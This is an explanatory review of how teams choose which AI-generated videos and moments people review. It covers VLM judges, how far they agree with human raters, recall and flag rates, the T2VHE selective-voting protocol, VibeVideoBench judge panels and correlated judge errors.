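# Choosing which generated videos and moments people review

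## What triage of generated video has to decide

Video generators are AI models that turn a written prompt, sometimes with a picture or an existing recording, into a clip that usually lasts a few seconds. A clip can look convincing at first glance and still contain a defect, such as a bottle label that turns to gibberish, a hand that passes through a table, or a dog that walks behind a tree and never comes out. Someone has to check the clip before a company publishes it or a researcher counts it as a success. Triage means ranking or filtering clips, or segments of them, to decide which ones people spend their limited viewing time on.

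Triage is needed because machines can generate clips faster than people can review them. Each new clip takes a prompt and some machine time, and many machines can run side by side overnight. A person needs at least a clip's running time to review it, and in practice much longer. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline at the company Anoki that turns product listings into 15-second video ads. Reviewers who worked without machine findings took a median of 2.9 minutes per ad, nearly twelve times its length. Marking and timing each error takes longer. In *Spotlight*, Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues (2025) paid people $1.10 per clip to write down each error with its start and end times. At their stated rate of $13 an hour, that is about five minutes per clip, for clips that averaged 6.5 seconds.

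At this pace, reviewing every clip in an ordinary test would take too long. A full run of VBench, an established test suite for video generators, requires 6,230 videos per generator, according to *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026). At five minutes a video, one annotator would need about 520 hours.

### Which clips, and which moments

Triage has to decide which clips a person reviews and which moments in those clips they should look at. If triage leaves out a defective clip, nobody sees the defect. If it includes the clip but points to the wrong moment, the reviewer may still notice the defect, though a reviewer who trusts the pointer may not look at the rest of the video.

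How much viewing time a good pointer saves depends on the length of the defect and of the video. In Chinchure and colleagues' data, the average error lasted 2.49 seconds, a little under 40% of the average clip. Failures to follow the prompt lasted longest, while objects popping in and out, unnatural motion and impossible bodies took up shorter segments. A pointer saves a few seconds on a six-second clip, but it could save much more on the videos of up to 15 minutes that Diao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeVideoBench*, ask AI agents to produce by writing code. Some defects can't be pinned to a single moment. Agarwaal and colleagues give the examples of a repeated scene and a background that jumps between scenes, which a viewer can notice only by comparing the scenes.

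Before choosing which clips to review, a team has to decide how bad a defect must be to count. Of the 600 clips in *Spotlight*, 484 had three or more marked errors, partly because the researchers kept only people who had found at least three errors per video for the second round of annotation. If any marked error makes a clip defective, a filter on clips will remove almost nothing, and triage is useful only for finding the moments to review. A team that rejects an ad only when the product looks wrong will have far fewer defective clips than one that also rejects dull endings.

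### What an automated judge does

Most triage starts with an automated judge, usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. A program extracts still frames from the clip and sends them to the model with written questions or a scoring guide. The model returns a score or a list of defects, sometimes with the time each occurs. Some judges also receive the soundtrack, but many VLMs cannot process sound.

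Inbasekar and colleagues use Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge generated videos. For each prompt, a language model writes ten questions on each of up to 16 aspects of quality, such as lighting, physical mechanics or whether objects persist. The judge answers every question with a whole number from 1 to 5 and a short justification, and the average of the ten numbers is the score for that aspect. The judge receives 32 frames spread evenly over the clip for composition and lighting, and 16 frames for the consistency of scenes and subjects. For motion, physics and human bodies, it receives about 12 frames, all from roughly the first two seconds. The researchers argue that faults in these aspects show most clearly at the start of an action, but the frames used to score physics would not include a ball that falls upwards in the fourth second of a five-second clip.

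Sampling frames limits which moments a judge sees before any triage begins. Two of the three judge panels in *VibeVideoBench* receive the whole video with sound, but at four frames per second for videos up to 150 seconds and at a lower rate for longer ones. An event shorter than a quarter of a second can fall between two frames.

### How far judges agree with people

Triage would be unnecessary if judges nearly always agreed with people, because the judge could decide alone. Researchers usually measure agreement by asking people which of two videos is better, then checking whether the judge gives that video the higher score, as it would half the time by chance.

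Kim, Jang and Yoo (2026), in *AVENUE*, had 13 people rank the results of several editing systems on 60 edits, which gave 260 pairs. Their main judge, Qwen3-Omni, matched an individual rater's preference on 67.0% of pairs, while two human raters matched each other on 71.1%. Four other judges scored from 56.8% to 66.2%. The videos were edits of real clips, not video generated from text alone. The figures also exclude pairs on which the judge was undecided, which probably raises the judges' scores slightly.

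People agree even less often on text-to-video clips. Inbasekar and colleagues collected 2,696 votes on 750 pairs from seven annotators, who agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. One annotator, a co-author, judged all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice on 89.7% of them. This is only one person, but it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from stable differences in what people care about, not from carelessness. The judge's scores, weighted to fit the human votes on 30 prompts, predicted 62.6% of the votes on 20 other prompts.

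A judge can agree with individual raters more often than the raters agree with each other. Suppose a share *p* of raters, at least half, prefers one video of a pair. Two raters drawn at random agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². A judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random rater with probability *p*, which is at least as large. With human agreement at 71.1%, such a judge would match individual raters on between 71% and 82% of pairs, depending on how evenly the disagreement is spread over the pairs. A judge at 67.0% may therefore have room to improve by several times its four-point gap to human agreement.

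Other studies report very different agreement rates for similar judges. In *VBVR-Pro* (2026), a test suite for visual reasoning in generated video, GPT-5.5 matched individual people's votes 54% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 52%, while people matched each other 77% of the time. That study allowed four outcomes per pair, so guessing would score well below 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 87.67% of 300 pairs in *Loupe* (2026), and on 72% to 100% in *VideoGen-Agent* (2026), depending on the task category.

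Part of the difference comes from whom the judge is compared with. *Loupe* and *VideoGen-Agent* use the majority of several raters, which removes individual taste. In Kim and colleagues' results, Gemini 3.1 Pro matches individual raters 66.2% of the time and the majority of twelve raters 73.6% of the time. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the videos, since pairs in which one video is obviously worse are easy for everyone to judge.

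Triage has to decide whether a single clip meets a fixed standard. None of these percentages measures that directly, because the better of two videos may still be unusable. Judges also differ a lot in how high they score. When Inbasekar and colleagues rescored 120 videos with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, it put the six generators in the same order as Gemini had, but the generators' average scores ranged from 2.95 to 3.25 with Claude and from 3.74 to 4.28 with Gemini. A rule that sends every clip below 3.5 to a person would probably flag most clips under Claude and far fewer under Gemini. A constant shift in scores doesn't change how generators rank, and errors on single clips average out over many prompts, but either can change the decision about a single clip.

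### Recall, precision and flag rate

A flag marks an item for human attention. Three proportions describe how well a set of flags works:

- The flag rate is the share of all items that triage flags.
- Recall is the share of truly defective items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly defective.

Recall means little without the flag rate. Flagging a random fraction *r* of items catches, on average, the same fraction of the defective ones, and flagging every item gives 100% recall.

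In this example, 100 of 1,000 clips are defective and the budget allows 200 views, so the flag rate is 20%. We assume that anyone who watches a defective clip always notices the defect.

| How the 200 clips are chosen | Defective clips found | Recall | Precision | Defective clips left unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 20 | 20% | 10% | about 80 |
| By a triage score with 60% recall | 60 | 60% | 30% | 40 |
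| By a perfect score | 100 | 100% | 50% | 0 |

The triage score finds three times as many defects as random selection for the same viewing time. This ratio is recall divided by flag rate (60% over 20%), and it always equals precision divided by the share of defective clips in the whole collection (30% over 10%). The 40 defective clips that triage missed are among the 800 it did not flag, so one in twenty of those clips is defective, compared with one in ten in the whole collection. At 2.9 minutes per clip, viewing the 200 flagged clips takes just under ten hours, and viewing all 1,000 would take about 48.

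High recall can overstate how well a judge picks out defects if it flags most scenes. At Anoki, the judge that checks the product flagged 91% of the scenes that at least one reviewer marked as showing the product wrong. But it also flagged 70% of all scenes, and Agarwaal and colleagues point out that random flags at that rate would have covered 70% of the marked ones. The judge's recall was therefore 1.3 times what chance would give. Even that ratio may be too high, because the reviewers saw the judge's findings on screen and could turn a finding into a mark with one click. Flagging most scenes can still be sensible where a missed defect reaches customers and a false flag takes only one click to handle, but triage then saves little viewing.

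Precision depends on how many clips in the collection are defective, as well as on the judge. If only 20 of the 1,000 clips were defective and the score still caught 60% of them at the same flag rate, reviewers would find 12 defective clips in 200 views, a precision of 6%. A judge tuned on a poor generator will therefore seem to get worse when the generator improves, even if the judge's recall stays the same.

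### What flagged clips cannot reveal

Suppose the team in the example watches its 200 flagged clips and finds 60 defective ones. It can now calculate the judge's precision, but not its recall, because that depends on how many of the 800 unwatched clips are also defective. Recall could be anywhere from 7%, if all of them are, to 100%, if none are. Watching more flagged clips would not help. This is called the selection problem, and it arises because the team sees only clips selected by the judge it wants to check.

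Triage can miss many defects. Reviewers at Anoki answer a fixed set of questions about each ad, including one on the script, and in 88 reviews they marked a script problem. Agarwaal and colleagues calculated that if the portal had skipped the script question whenever the script judge passed the ad, it would have skipped the question in 60 of those 88 reviews. Most of the script problems would then have gone unrecorded, and the script judge would have looked much better than it was.

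To estimate how many defects triage missed, people need to label a random sample of the passed clips as well as the flagged ones. They should label blind, without having seen any judge's output, because that output can influence the labels used to test the judge. For blind labels, Agarwaal and colleagues used 120 scenes from other ads, which people had labelled before any of the judges existed.

A team that has 200 human views to allocate can choose clips in several ways. It can pick clips on which two or more judges disagree, or clips on which a single judge is uncertain, for example because its answers to related questions vary widely. It can also rank clips by an anomaly score, which measures how far each clip departs from what a model trained on other footage predicts will happen next. A random draw gives every clip a known chance of selection regardless of its scores, so it can also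 find defects that every judge missed.

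## The T2VHE protocol: human votes for comparisons that metrics cannot settle

*Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced T2VHE (Text-to-Video Human Evaluation), a protocol that ranks video generators by human votes on pairs of clips. An optional dynamic evaluation module chooses which pairs people vote on. It starts with pairs that automated metrics score nearly the same, because those scores give no reason to prefer either clip.

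The T2VHE experiment tested models that are now out of date. It compared two closed commercial products, Gen2 and Pika, with the open models TF-T2V, Latte and Videocrafter2, the last of which produced clips of 512 by 320 pixels. Two years later, *RAVEN-Eval* (Jia, Qian and colleagues, 2026) included none of these five among the 20 generators it ranked, which included Seedance 2, Kling 3.0 and Veo 3.1. But Zhang and colleagues also had people vote on every pair, so they could check selective voting against the complete result.

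The T2VHE study took 200 prompts from VBench, in eight categories such as food, animals and vehicles, and had five generators each make a clip for every prompt. The five clips for each prompt form ten pairs, which gives 2,000 pairs. For each pair, annotators chose the better clip on six criteria: video quality, consistency over time, motion, match to the prompt, ethics and overall preference. Complete voting therefore required 12,000 answers per person. That number rises steeply with the number of generators, because *n* generators form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs per prompt, or 190 pairs for 20 generators.

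### How the module chooses pairs

Before anyone votes, VBench's automated scorers rate every clip on seven measures: subject consistency, flicker, smoothness of motion, amount of motion, aesthetic quality, image quality and overall consistency. A program puts the seven ratings on a common scale and adds them to give each clip one score. For each pair of clips from the same prompt, it then calculates a value that is highest when the two scores are equal and decays exponentially towards zero as the gap between them widens. It adds up the ten values for each prompt and sorts the prompts by total, so that those with the most closely matched clips come first.

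People vote on the first 200 pairs in this order. Because the program sorts whole prompts, these 200 consist of all ten pairs from each of 20 prompts, and the two clips in some pairs may have very different scores. Adding up the measures also hides differences that the separate measures would show. A clip with beautiful frames and jerky motion can get the same total as a dull, smooth one. Pairs showing food or buildings came near the top more often than pairs showing vehicles, scenery or animals, which the metrics separated more easily.

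The votes then give each generator a strength, using a statistical model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. If generators A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, the model gives these probabilities for a single vote:

- P(A wins) = *a* / (*a* + θ*b*)
- P(B wins) = *b* / (θ*a* + *b*)
- P(tie) = (θ² − 1)*ab* / [(*a* + θ*b*)(θ*a* + *b*)]

The parameter θ sets how often people call a tie, with no ties at θ = 1 and more as θ increases. For each of the six questions separately, a program searches for the generator strengths and the θ that make the recorded votes most probable. A simple win rate would not work because selective voting gives generators unequal opponents, so a good generator that met mostly strong rivals would have a low win rate.

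After the first 200 pairs, the module works through the remaining 1,800 in batches of 80. It skips the vote on some pairs at random, and a skip is more likely the further apart the two generators' current strengths are. The metric scores of the two clips affect only the pair's place in the queue. New votes update the strengths, and voting ends when the ranking on all six questions has stayed the same for several updates in a row.

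Anyone rebuilding the module will have to resolve some contradictions in the paper. Its appendix sets the probability of skipping a pair with the same kind of decay function that measures closeness. Taken literally, this would skip the most closely matched pairs most often, contrary to the stated aim and the published skip counts. The paper also gives two update schedules, after every batch and after every five batches. The slower schedule would allow only four updates after the first 200 pairs, so nearly all the saving would have to come from skipped pairs rather than the stopping rule.

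### What the validation found

Trained annotators who used the module voted on an average of 1,068 of the 2,000 pairs, or 53%. On all six questions, their votes ranked the five generators in the same order as complete voting by trained annotators. The strengths differed by at most 0.19. For example, Latte's strength on matching the prompt was 1.43 with complete voting and 1.62 with selective voting.

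The skipped pairs mostly involved Gen2, which people clearly preferred to the other four.

| Pairs of generators | Share of all pairs | Recorded skips | Share of skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen2 against any other | 40% | 848 | 76% |
| Pika against an open model | 30% | 217 | 19% |
| Two open models | 30% | 51 | 5% |

Only the proportions in this table are usable. Each pair of generators was compared on 200 prompts, but the paper lists more than 200 skips for three of Gen2's four opponents. The total of 1,116 is also higher than the 932 pairs that the average annotator did not vote on.

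Gen2's strength was less certain because it received fewer votes. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly resampled each person's votes to see how much the estimates varied, and found a wide interval for Gen2 and narrow ones for the others. Even the bottom of Gen2's interval was above the other four generators, so its first place was not in doubt. Finding out how far ahead it was would have required the skipped votes.

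To study how the number of votes grows with the number of generators, the researchers took all 25 combinations of two, three or four generators and replayed the module on votes they had already collected. The growth was almost linear, whereas the number of votes in complete voting grows with the square of the number of generators. They then projected this trend to larger numbers of generators. The projection is weaker evidence than the 53% figure because the 25 combinations share the same five generators and the same votes. It also depends on which generators are added. The module saves votes when generators differ clearly in strength, and it skipped very few contests between the three open models, which were close in strength. Adding ten similar generators would probably bring the number of votes back towards that of complete voting.

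This matters for current generators because Jia and colleagues report that quality differences between the best ones have become hard to see. Some pairs in their ranking are still easy to tell apart. On a scale like that of chess ratings, the top five of the 20 text-to-video generators are within about 107 points of each other, while the last is about 1,000 points below the first. A module like this one would save votes on comparisons between the top and bottom of the list, but few on comparisons among the leaders, where a buyer most needs help.

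### Ranking generators and clearing clips

Skipping easy pairs makes sense as long as the goal is to rank the generators. If one generator is far ahead of another, one more vote is unlikely to change their order, and people can use the time to compare a closer pair. But skipping the vote also loses information about the two clips people would have compared.

With complete voting, Gen2 had a strength of 2.96 on overall preference and Videocrafter2 had 0.76. If θ is 1.5, a value chosen here as an example, the formula predicts that Gen2's clip wins 72% of their contests, ties 13% and loses 15%. A reviewer would most want to look at the Gen2 clips that lose, but the module skips many of them because Gen2 is good on average. *VibeVideoBench* uses judges from 2026 to measure this difference between ranking generators and judging single videos.

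A generator's rank can change with the type of prompt. On overall preference, Latte ranked second of five generators for food but last for people. Gen2 ranked first in all eight categories, so the reversals were among generators of similar strength. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an evaluation should cover many categories to get a more stable average. But that average hides Latte's last place for people, which a team checking clips of people would need to know about.

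The winner of a comparison may still be unusable. *VBVR-Pro* therefore has annotators rate each video separately and derives preferences from the ratings. It counts ties between two failed videos separately from ties between two better ones, because most of the generated videos failed. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) collected both comparisons and ratings of single videos, and followed the ratings where they clearly contradicted a comparison. T2VHE avoided ratings of single videos because people find them harder to give and disagree about them more. That is a reasonable choice for a ranking, but deciding whether to publish a clip still requires rating it on its own.

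Single votes are also noisy. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 means everyone agrees. Among the trained annotators in T2VHE, it was 0.28 for overall preference and between 0.11 and 0.34 across the six questions. Hundreds of such votes can still produce a stable ranking, but one person's vote on one pair is much weaker evidence about those two clips.

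The module's other weak point is a pair in which the metrics strongly favor the worse clip. Three of the seven metrics measure whether the subject stays consistent, whether the motion is smooth and whether the video is free of flicker, and a clip in which almost nothing happens can score well on all three. Suppose the prompt asks for a dog catching a ball, and one clip shows a dog standing still while the other shows a slightly ragged catch. The still clip may score much higher, and that large gap would tend to move the prompt down the queue. If the still clip's generator is also well ahead in the ranking, the module will probably skip the vote, and no reviewer will catch the error.

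Measuring how often large score gaps mislead requires human votes on some of the pairs that have them. *Beyond Prompt Imitation* (2026) collected such votes to check its own automated score. Ten people compared 128 pairs of generated videos, chosen to cover small and large score gaps. The majority agreed with the score on 80.3% of the pairs that had an overall preference. A sample like this can test whether large gaps deserve trust, which T2VHE's queue relies on as an assumption.

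A team that checks single clips would have the same problem if it copied the idea by reviewing only the clips whose scores are closest to the pass mark. A clip with a garbled label and a very high score would never reach a reviewer.

### Whether later evaluations took it up

Most later evaluations of video generators have not chosen pairs by how closely matched they are. *VBench-2.0* (2025) had people compare all six pairings of four generators. Inbasekar and colleagues showed people the least-reviewed pairs first until all 750 had votes. For *MSAVBench* (2026), 30 experts made 1,200 comparisons between 16 generators, on pairs sampled evenly across genres. *VBVR-Pro* saved effort by using only one example of each task, but kept all 28 pairings of its eight generators. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) cites T2VHE's halved cost but studies whether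 viewers' eye movements can measure quality.

Two projects did choose pairs selectively, but they used the generators' estimated strengths rather than metric scores for individual clips. *K-Sort Arena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a public voting site for image and video generators that shows four outputs at a time. In a simulation with 50 generators, its method needed 716 comparisons to find the correct order, against 11,692 for random pairs rated with Elo, the chess rating system. Ranking four outputs compares six pairs at once, so the fairer comparison is about 4,300 pairs against 11,692, a saving of almost two thirds. The simulated votes came from a preset order of the generators, so the simulation tests the ranking calculations more than human voting.

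Li and colleagues also tried matching only generators of nearly equal strength, but this did not give a stable overall ranking. They explain that each generator is then compared with only the same few others, so their method also favours pairs that have rarely been compared. T2VHE partly avoids this problem because its first 200 pairs include every pairing of generators and its later skips are random.

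Jia and colleagues came closest to T2VHE's approach when they collected human votes to check their AI judges. Five experts each began with randomly chosen pairs on 50 tasks, and every generator appeared in four comparisons per task. A program then chose pairs whose generators had uncertain or similar strengths, and gave a bonus to generators that had appeared less often. Voting on a task stopped when the last three rankings nearly agreed and the remaining uncertainty was low. They used this schedule to save the experts' time, but their experiments tested the AI judges, not the schedule.

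They did test a related shortcut on votes from AI judges, which had already compared every pair of 20 generators. They treated five generators as newcomers and compared each one with only five or ten of the other 15, chosen from across the ranking. This cut the total number of pairs by 32% with five opponents and 18% with ten. The resulting rankings had a correlation of a little over 0.8 with the complete one, where 1 would mean the same order. Skipping comparisons therefore changed some places in the ranking of 20 generators. T2VHE's test was less likely to reveal such changes because it used only five generators, one of them far ahead.

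## VibeVideoBench: what disagreement among three judge panels reveals

A team that runs several automated judges on the same clips can send people the clips the judges disagree on. For *VibeVideoBench*, Diao and colleagues had three panels of judges score every video and asked people to compare pairs of the same videos. They did not test disagreement as a way to choose videos for review, but their figures allow some estimates of how common it is and how well this method would work.

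VibeVideoBench gives an AI agent a written specification, often with data or images, and one hour to write programs that draw every frame and produce the sound. The agent may use a text-to-speech tool but no image or video generator. The 239 tasks include classroom lessons, data stories, product demos and scenes from invented game levels. Programs can draw text and numbers exactly, so the defects differ from those in generated footage. For example, one task asks for a game character that grows after touching a mushroom, and a video fails that requirement if he stays small.

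Nine agent systems from six labs attempted every task and produced 1,927 playable videos. If the videos kept to their target lengths, that is about 90 hours of footage.

### Three panels and a human vote

Each panel received the task's text and a rubric with about 54 checks, which the judge marked as passed, failed, unknown or not applicable. The judge also scored five aspects of the video from 1 to 5: picture quality, aesthetics, the logic of the content, timing and motion, and sound. The video's overall score is the average of these five scores.

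The first panel was Google's Gemini 4 Argon and the second was Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both received the whole video with its sound. In the third, called the split panel here, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged the picture from 24 to 300 still frames, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash judged the sound and how well it matched the picture.

For the human comparison, people read the full specification and watched two videos for the same task side by side, without knowing which systems had made them. They could choose either video, call a tie, or mark both as bad. The published win rates imply that they chose one video over the other a little more than 200 times.

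The average of the three panels ranked the nine systems in the same order as people did, except for the last two places (Spearman's correlation 0.98). On individual pairs, the average agreed with the human vote 73.3% of the time, give or take about six points, given about 200 votes.

Both results can hold because averaging over many videos reduces independent errors. If a judge is typically off by half a point on one video, its average over 200 videos would be off by only about 0.035 points. Averaging does not remove errors that consistently favour one system. People preferred GPT-5.6 Sol's videos 16 percentage points less often than the judges did and Gemini 3.8 Flash's videos 11 points more often, and these two systems changed places.

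| Panel | Correlation with the human ranking | Agreement on pairs it did not tie | Pairs it tied | Agreement with ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.98 | 70.5% | 18% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.80 | 73.3% | 46% | 63% |
| Split panel | 0.90 | 69.6% | 14% | 67% |
| Average of the three | 0.98 | 73.3% | 6% | 72% |

The last column follows from the two before it, and it changes which panel looks best. Flash seems to be the most accurate single panel, but it gave equal scores in almost half of the pairs where people had a preference. About 70% of its scores were 4s. Averaging the panels' scores breaks most of these ties and raises agreement by about five points over the best single panel, so the three panels probably do not all make the same mistakes.

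The panels disagreed with each other about as often as they disagreed with people. Any two panels ranked a pair of videos of the same task in the same order 66% to 70% of the time. They agreed on the rubric's individual checks 91% to 95% of the time, but largely because most checks pass. Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.42 to 0.54.

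### Pairs that people called "both bad"

The average judge score was 3.81 on pairs that people marked as both bad and 3.83 on pairs where people preferred one video. Both videos scored below 3.5 in only 4% of the "both bad" pairs, so a pass mark of 3.5 would have let through at least one bad video in the other 96%.

This result is worse for triage than the 73%, because the scores gave almost no indication that neither video was good enough. If the panels disagreed about these videos, a disagreement rule would have caught some of them, but we can't tell from the averages whether they did.

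*ManimAgent* (2026), a system that makes teaching videos by writing code, had a similar problem with a single judge. On 37 videos, a VLM's pass or fail verdicts matched people's votes on usability 49% of the time, with a kappa of −0.07. The same VLM had guided repairs to the videos, which had presumably already removed many of the flaws it could detect. Its final score would then be of little use for telling good videos from bad ones.

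### Measuring disagreement

A triage rule can use at least three measures. The spread is the gap between the highest and lowest scores the judges give a clip. A split verdict means some judges pass the clip and others fail it. The margin is the gap between the scores of two competing clips or, for a single clip, between its average score and the pass mark. When the margin is small, a small change in one judge's score could reverse the result, even if the judges agree.

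In this invented example, three judges score four clips and the pass mark is 3.5.

| Clip | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average | Spread | Verdicts | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfume bottle turning on a table (no defect) | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.50 | 0.2 | 3 pass | 1.00 |
| Runner whose feet slide over the ground (defective) | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.70 | 1.1 | 2 pass, 1 fail | 0.20 |
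| Street scene that is rather dark (people disagree) | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.57 | 0.3 | 2 pass, 1 fail | 0.07 |
| Singer whose voice lags a second behind her lips (defective) | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.40 | 0.2 | 3 pass | 0.90 |

A reviewer with time for one clip would watch the runner if choosing by spread, or the street if choosing by margin. Split verdicts flag both clips without ranking them. None of these measures flags the singer clip, whose scores are close to those of the flawless bottle clip. Reviewers would find its bad sound only by watching every clip or happening to pick that one.

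Some judges are stricter than others, so the raw spread in their scores combines differences in strictness with disagreement about a particular clip. In Diao and colleagues' data, the average score was 3.61 from Argon, 4.01 from Flash and 4.03 from the split panel, so a typical video has a spread of about 0.4 from strictness alone. Subtracting each judge's average removes most of this effect, but not all of it, because Argon was much harsher on some systems than on others. Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored videos made by their own models about 0.2 points higher than the other panels did, although part of Flash's difference comes from its general leniency towards weaker systems.

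Some of the remaining spread is noise. When the researchers re-encoded 30 videos without changing their content and had Argon score them again, the scores rose by 0.12 on average. They concluded that score gaps of 0.1 to 0.2 between individual videos mean little.

Strictness has an even larger effect on split verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 delivered a video for every task, and 84% of its videos had no failed core check under Argon, compared with 93% under Flash and 52% under the split panel. At least 41% of its videos must therefore have passed under Flash and failed under the split panel. A rule that flags every split would send people at least two fifths of the videos from one of the two best systems, largely because one panel is stricter. For splits to be useful, a team would need to set a separate pass mark for each judge or require more than one failed check.

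### How much a small margin catches

The benchmark gives direct evidence for only one measure, the margin between two videos' average scores. The judges agreed with the human vote on 63% of pairs when the margin was less than 0.2, and on 86% when it was 0.5 or more.

About a third of the pairs fell into the closest group, and the judges disagreed with the human vote on 37% of them. That accounts for about 12 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement in the whole set. Sending this group to people would therefore reach a little under half of the disagreements, about 1.4 times as many as sending the same number of random pairs. Selecting the group would take no work beyond the judging itself.

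*ReFigBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern with many more votes. It tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, so it involves no video. Across 2,990 votes that favored one result over the other, a single automated judge agreed with people 72.4% of the time. It agreed 46.7% of the time at the smallest margins, no better than chance, and 87.0% at the largest. The closest 31% of comparisons contained about half of all disagreements.

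Two people who compared the same figures agreed only 59.1% of the time, less often than the judge agreed with a single person. Another person might therefore have agreed with the judge on many of its apparent errors.

### When people disagree too

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tests whether a process continues in a generated video while the viewer cannot see it. In one task, a curtain drops in front of a burning fuse, and the fuse should be shorter when the curtain lifts. Gemini 3.1 Pro answers separate yes-or-no questions about whether the view was blocked, the requested action took place, the process continued, the physics is plausible and the scene stays coherent. Three people answered the same questions for 180 of the videos.

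On physical plausibility, the model agreed with individual people 70.0% of the time, and people agreed with each other 72.2% of the time. On all five questions, the model tended to disagree with people on the same videos that people disagreed about. Ma and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to two kinds of ambiguity. Some questions need a threshold that nobody has set, such as how flat an air mattress must be to count as deflated. Others depend on which flaws a viewer considers important. For example, one person may ignore a small jump in the picture that another treats as a failure.

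Part of the link between disagreement among people and models' disagreement with them is automatic, because when three people split two to one on a yes-or-no question, any answer a model gives must contradict at least one of them. Better evidence would show that models also disagree more with each other on the items that divide people, since that measure doesn't count mismatches with any person. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found this for 13 language models that labelled texts. The models' agreement with a person also fell from 0.89 on texts where two other people agreed to 0.66 on texts where those two disagreed. Video adds a source of disagreement that texts don't have, because one viewer may miss a defect that lasts half a second.

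Judges can disagree for reasons that need different responses in triage. If one judge overlooked a vanishing object, a reviewer can settle the matter in seconds. If the judges differ over whether a street is too dark, a reviewer can only add another opinion, which a second reviewer may not share. The team then needs a written rule about darkness. A few such clips are worth discussing as a group, but once the rule exists to settle later cases, sending them to individual reviewers wastes viewing time.

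How often people agree with each other suggests which cause is more likely. In Ma and colleagues' study, people judging the coherence of the scene agreed with each other 91.1% of the time and with the model 86.0% of the time. When people agree this much, a judge that disagrees with them is more often wrong. In one such case, the model mistook the fast motion of a stick for teleportation.

Their figures for whether the view was properly blocked are harder to interpret. The model agreed with people 87.8% of the time, while people agreed with each other 65.9% of the time. If three people had labelled every video, that 65.9% would have limited any model to 83% agreement, because a model can match at most two of the three when they disagree. Some labels were probably missing, or the two percentages cover different videos.

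### Do judges with different strengths make a better panel?

A panel should find more defects if its members are good at noticing different things. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined such differences in 16 VLMs from eight model families. The paper used 200 generated videos to build its method and 100 to test it. People had rated each video from 1 to 5 for physical plausibility.

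The paper's method, JudgeFit, gives each judge its own list of error types, or taxonomy. The judge first describes the physical errors in the 200 videos in its own words. A language model groups these descriptions into a few named types, and the judge scores every video on each type. A statistical fit then compares the scores with the human ratings to find types that are uninformative, overlap with others or are applied inconsistently by the judge. The language model rewrites the list to fix these faults, and the program keeps a new version only if it predicts the ratings better and the separate types add information beyond an overall impression of quality.

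Replacing a fixed list of four areas of physics with the tailored lists raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.239 to 0.315. Every judge improved, but the correlations still ranged from 0.138 for GLM-4.6V to 0.484 for Gemini 3 Flash in its thinking mode. With 100 test videos, each correlation is uncertain by almost 0.2 either way, so small differences between judges mean little. Even the highest correlation is too weak for a judge to approve clips without human review.

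The lists overlapped a great deal. Of 24 physical concepts, 21 appeared in the lists of at least three judges. Momentum, trajectory and rigidity each appeared in 15 of the 16 lists, and gravity in 14. The lists differed on less visible effects. Only two judges covered buoyancy, and only two covered surface tension. Five covered impenetrability, the rule that solid objects cannot pass through each other, which matters for defects such as a hand going through a table.

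Cao and colleagues did not combine the judges into panels, but if three of the 16 were drawn at random, there would be a 35% chance that at least one had a list covering buoyancy and a 71% chance that at least one had a list covering impenetrability. Choosing judges by what their lists cover would do better than drawing them at random or taking one from each company.

A mixed panel is also more useful for flagging clips than for voting on them. If only one of three judges fails a clip because a stone floats on water, a majority vote still passes it, but a rule that flags split verdicts sends it to a person.

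These lists are only a rough guide to what a judge can detect. Each contains about four error types, and the method deletes types that do not help to predict the ratings of 200 particular videos, so a judge may be able to detect a concept that is missing from its list. A judge may also name a concept that it cannot detect. GLM-4.6V in its thinking mode covered 18 concepts, as many as the best judge, but reached a correlation of only 0.163.

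A more varied panel can also produce more disagreement without giving reviewers more information. InternVL3-8B, which the researchers tried and left out, reported no errors in any video. Adding it to a panel would turn every unanimous failure into a split verdict.

### Errors that all judges share

Unanimous approval would be strong evidence if judges made their errors independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether they do on a text task. Nine language models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people.

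The analysis measures how far two judges go wrong on the same items with a correlation that is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. At the same correlation, a panel of three is worth about 1.7, and even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the majority vote of all nine.

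All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. Ambiguous items explain only a small part of this. Kohli found that how much people disagreed about each item explained 7% of the shortfall against independent voting, or 14% with a finer division of the items. The judges also shared a tendency to report contradictions where people saw none.

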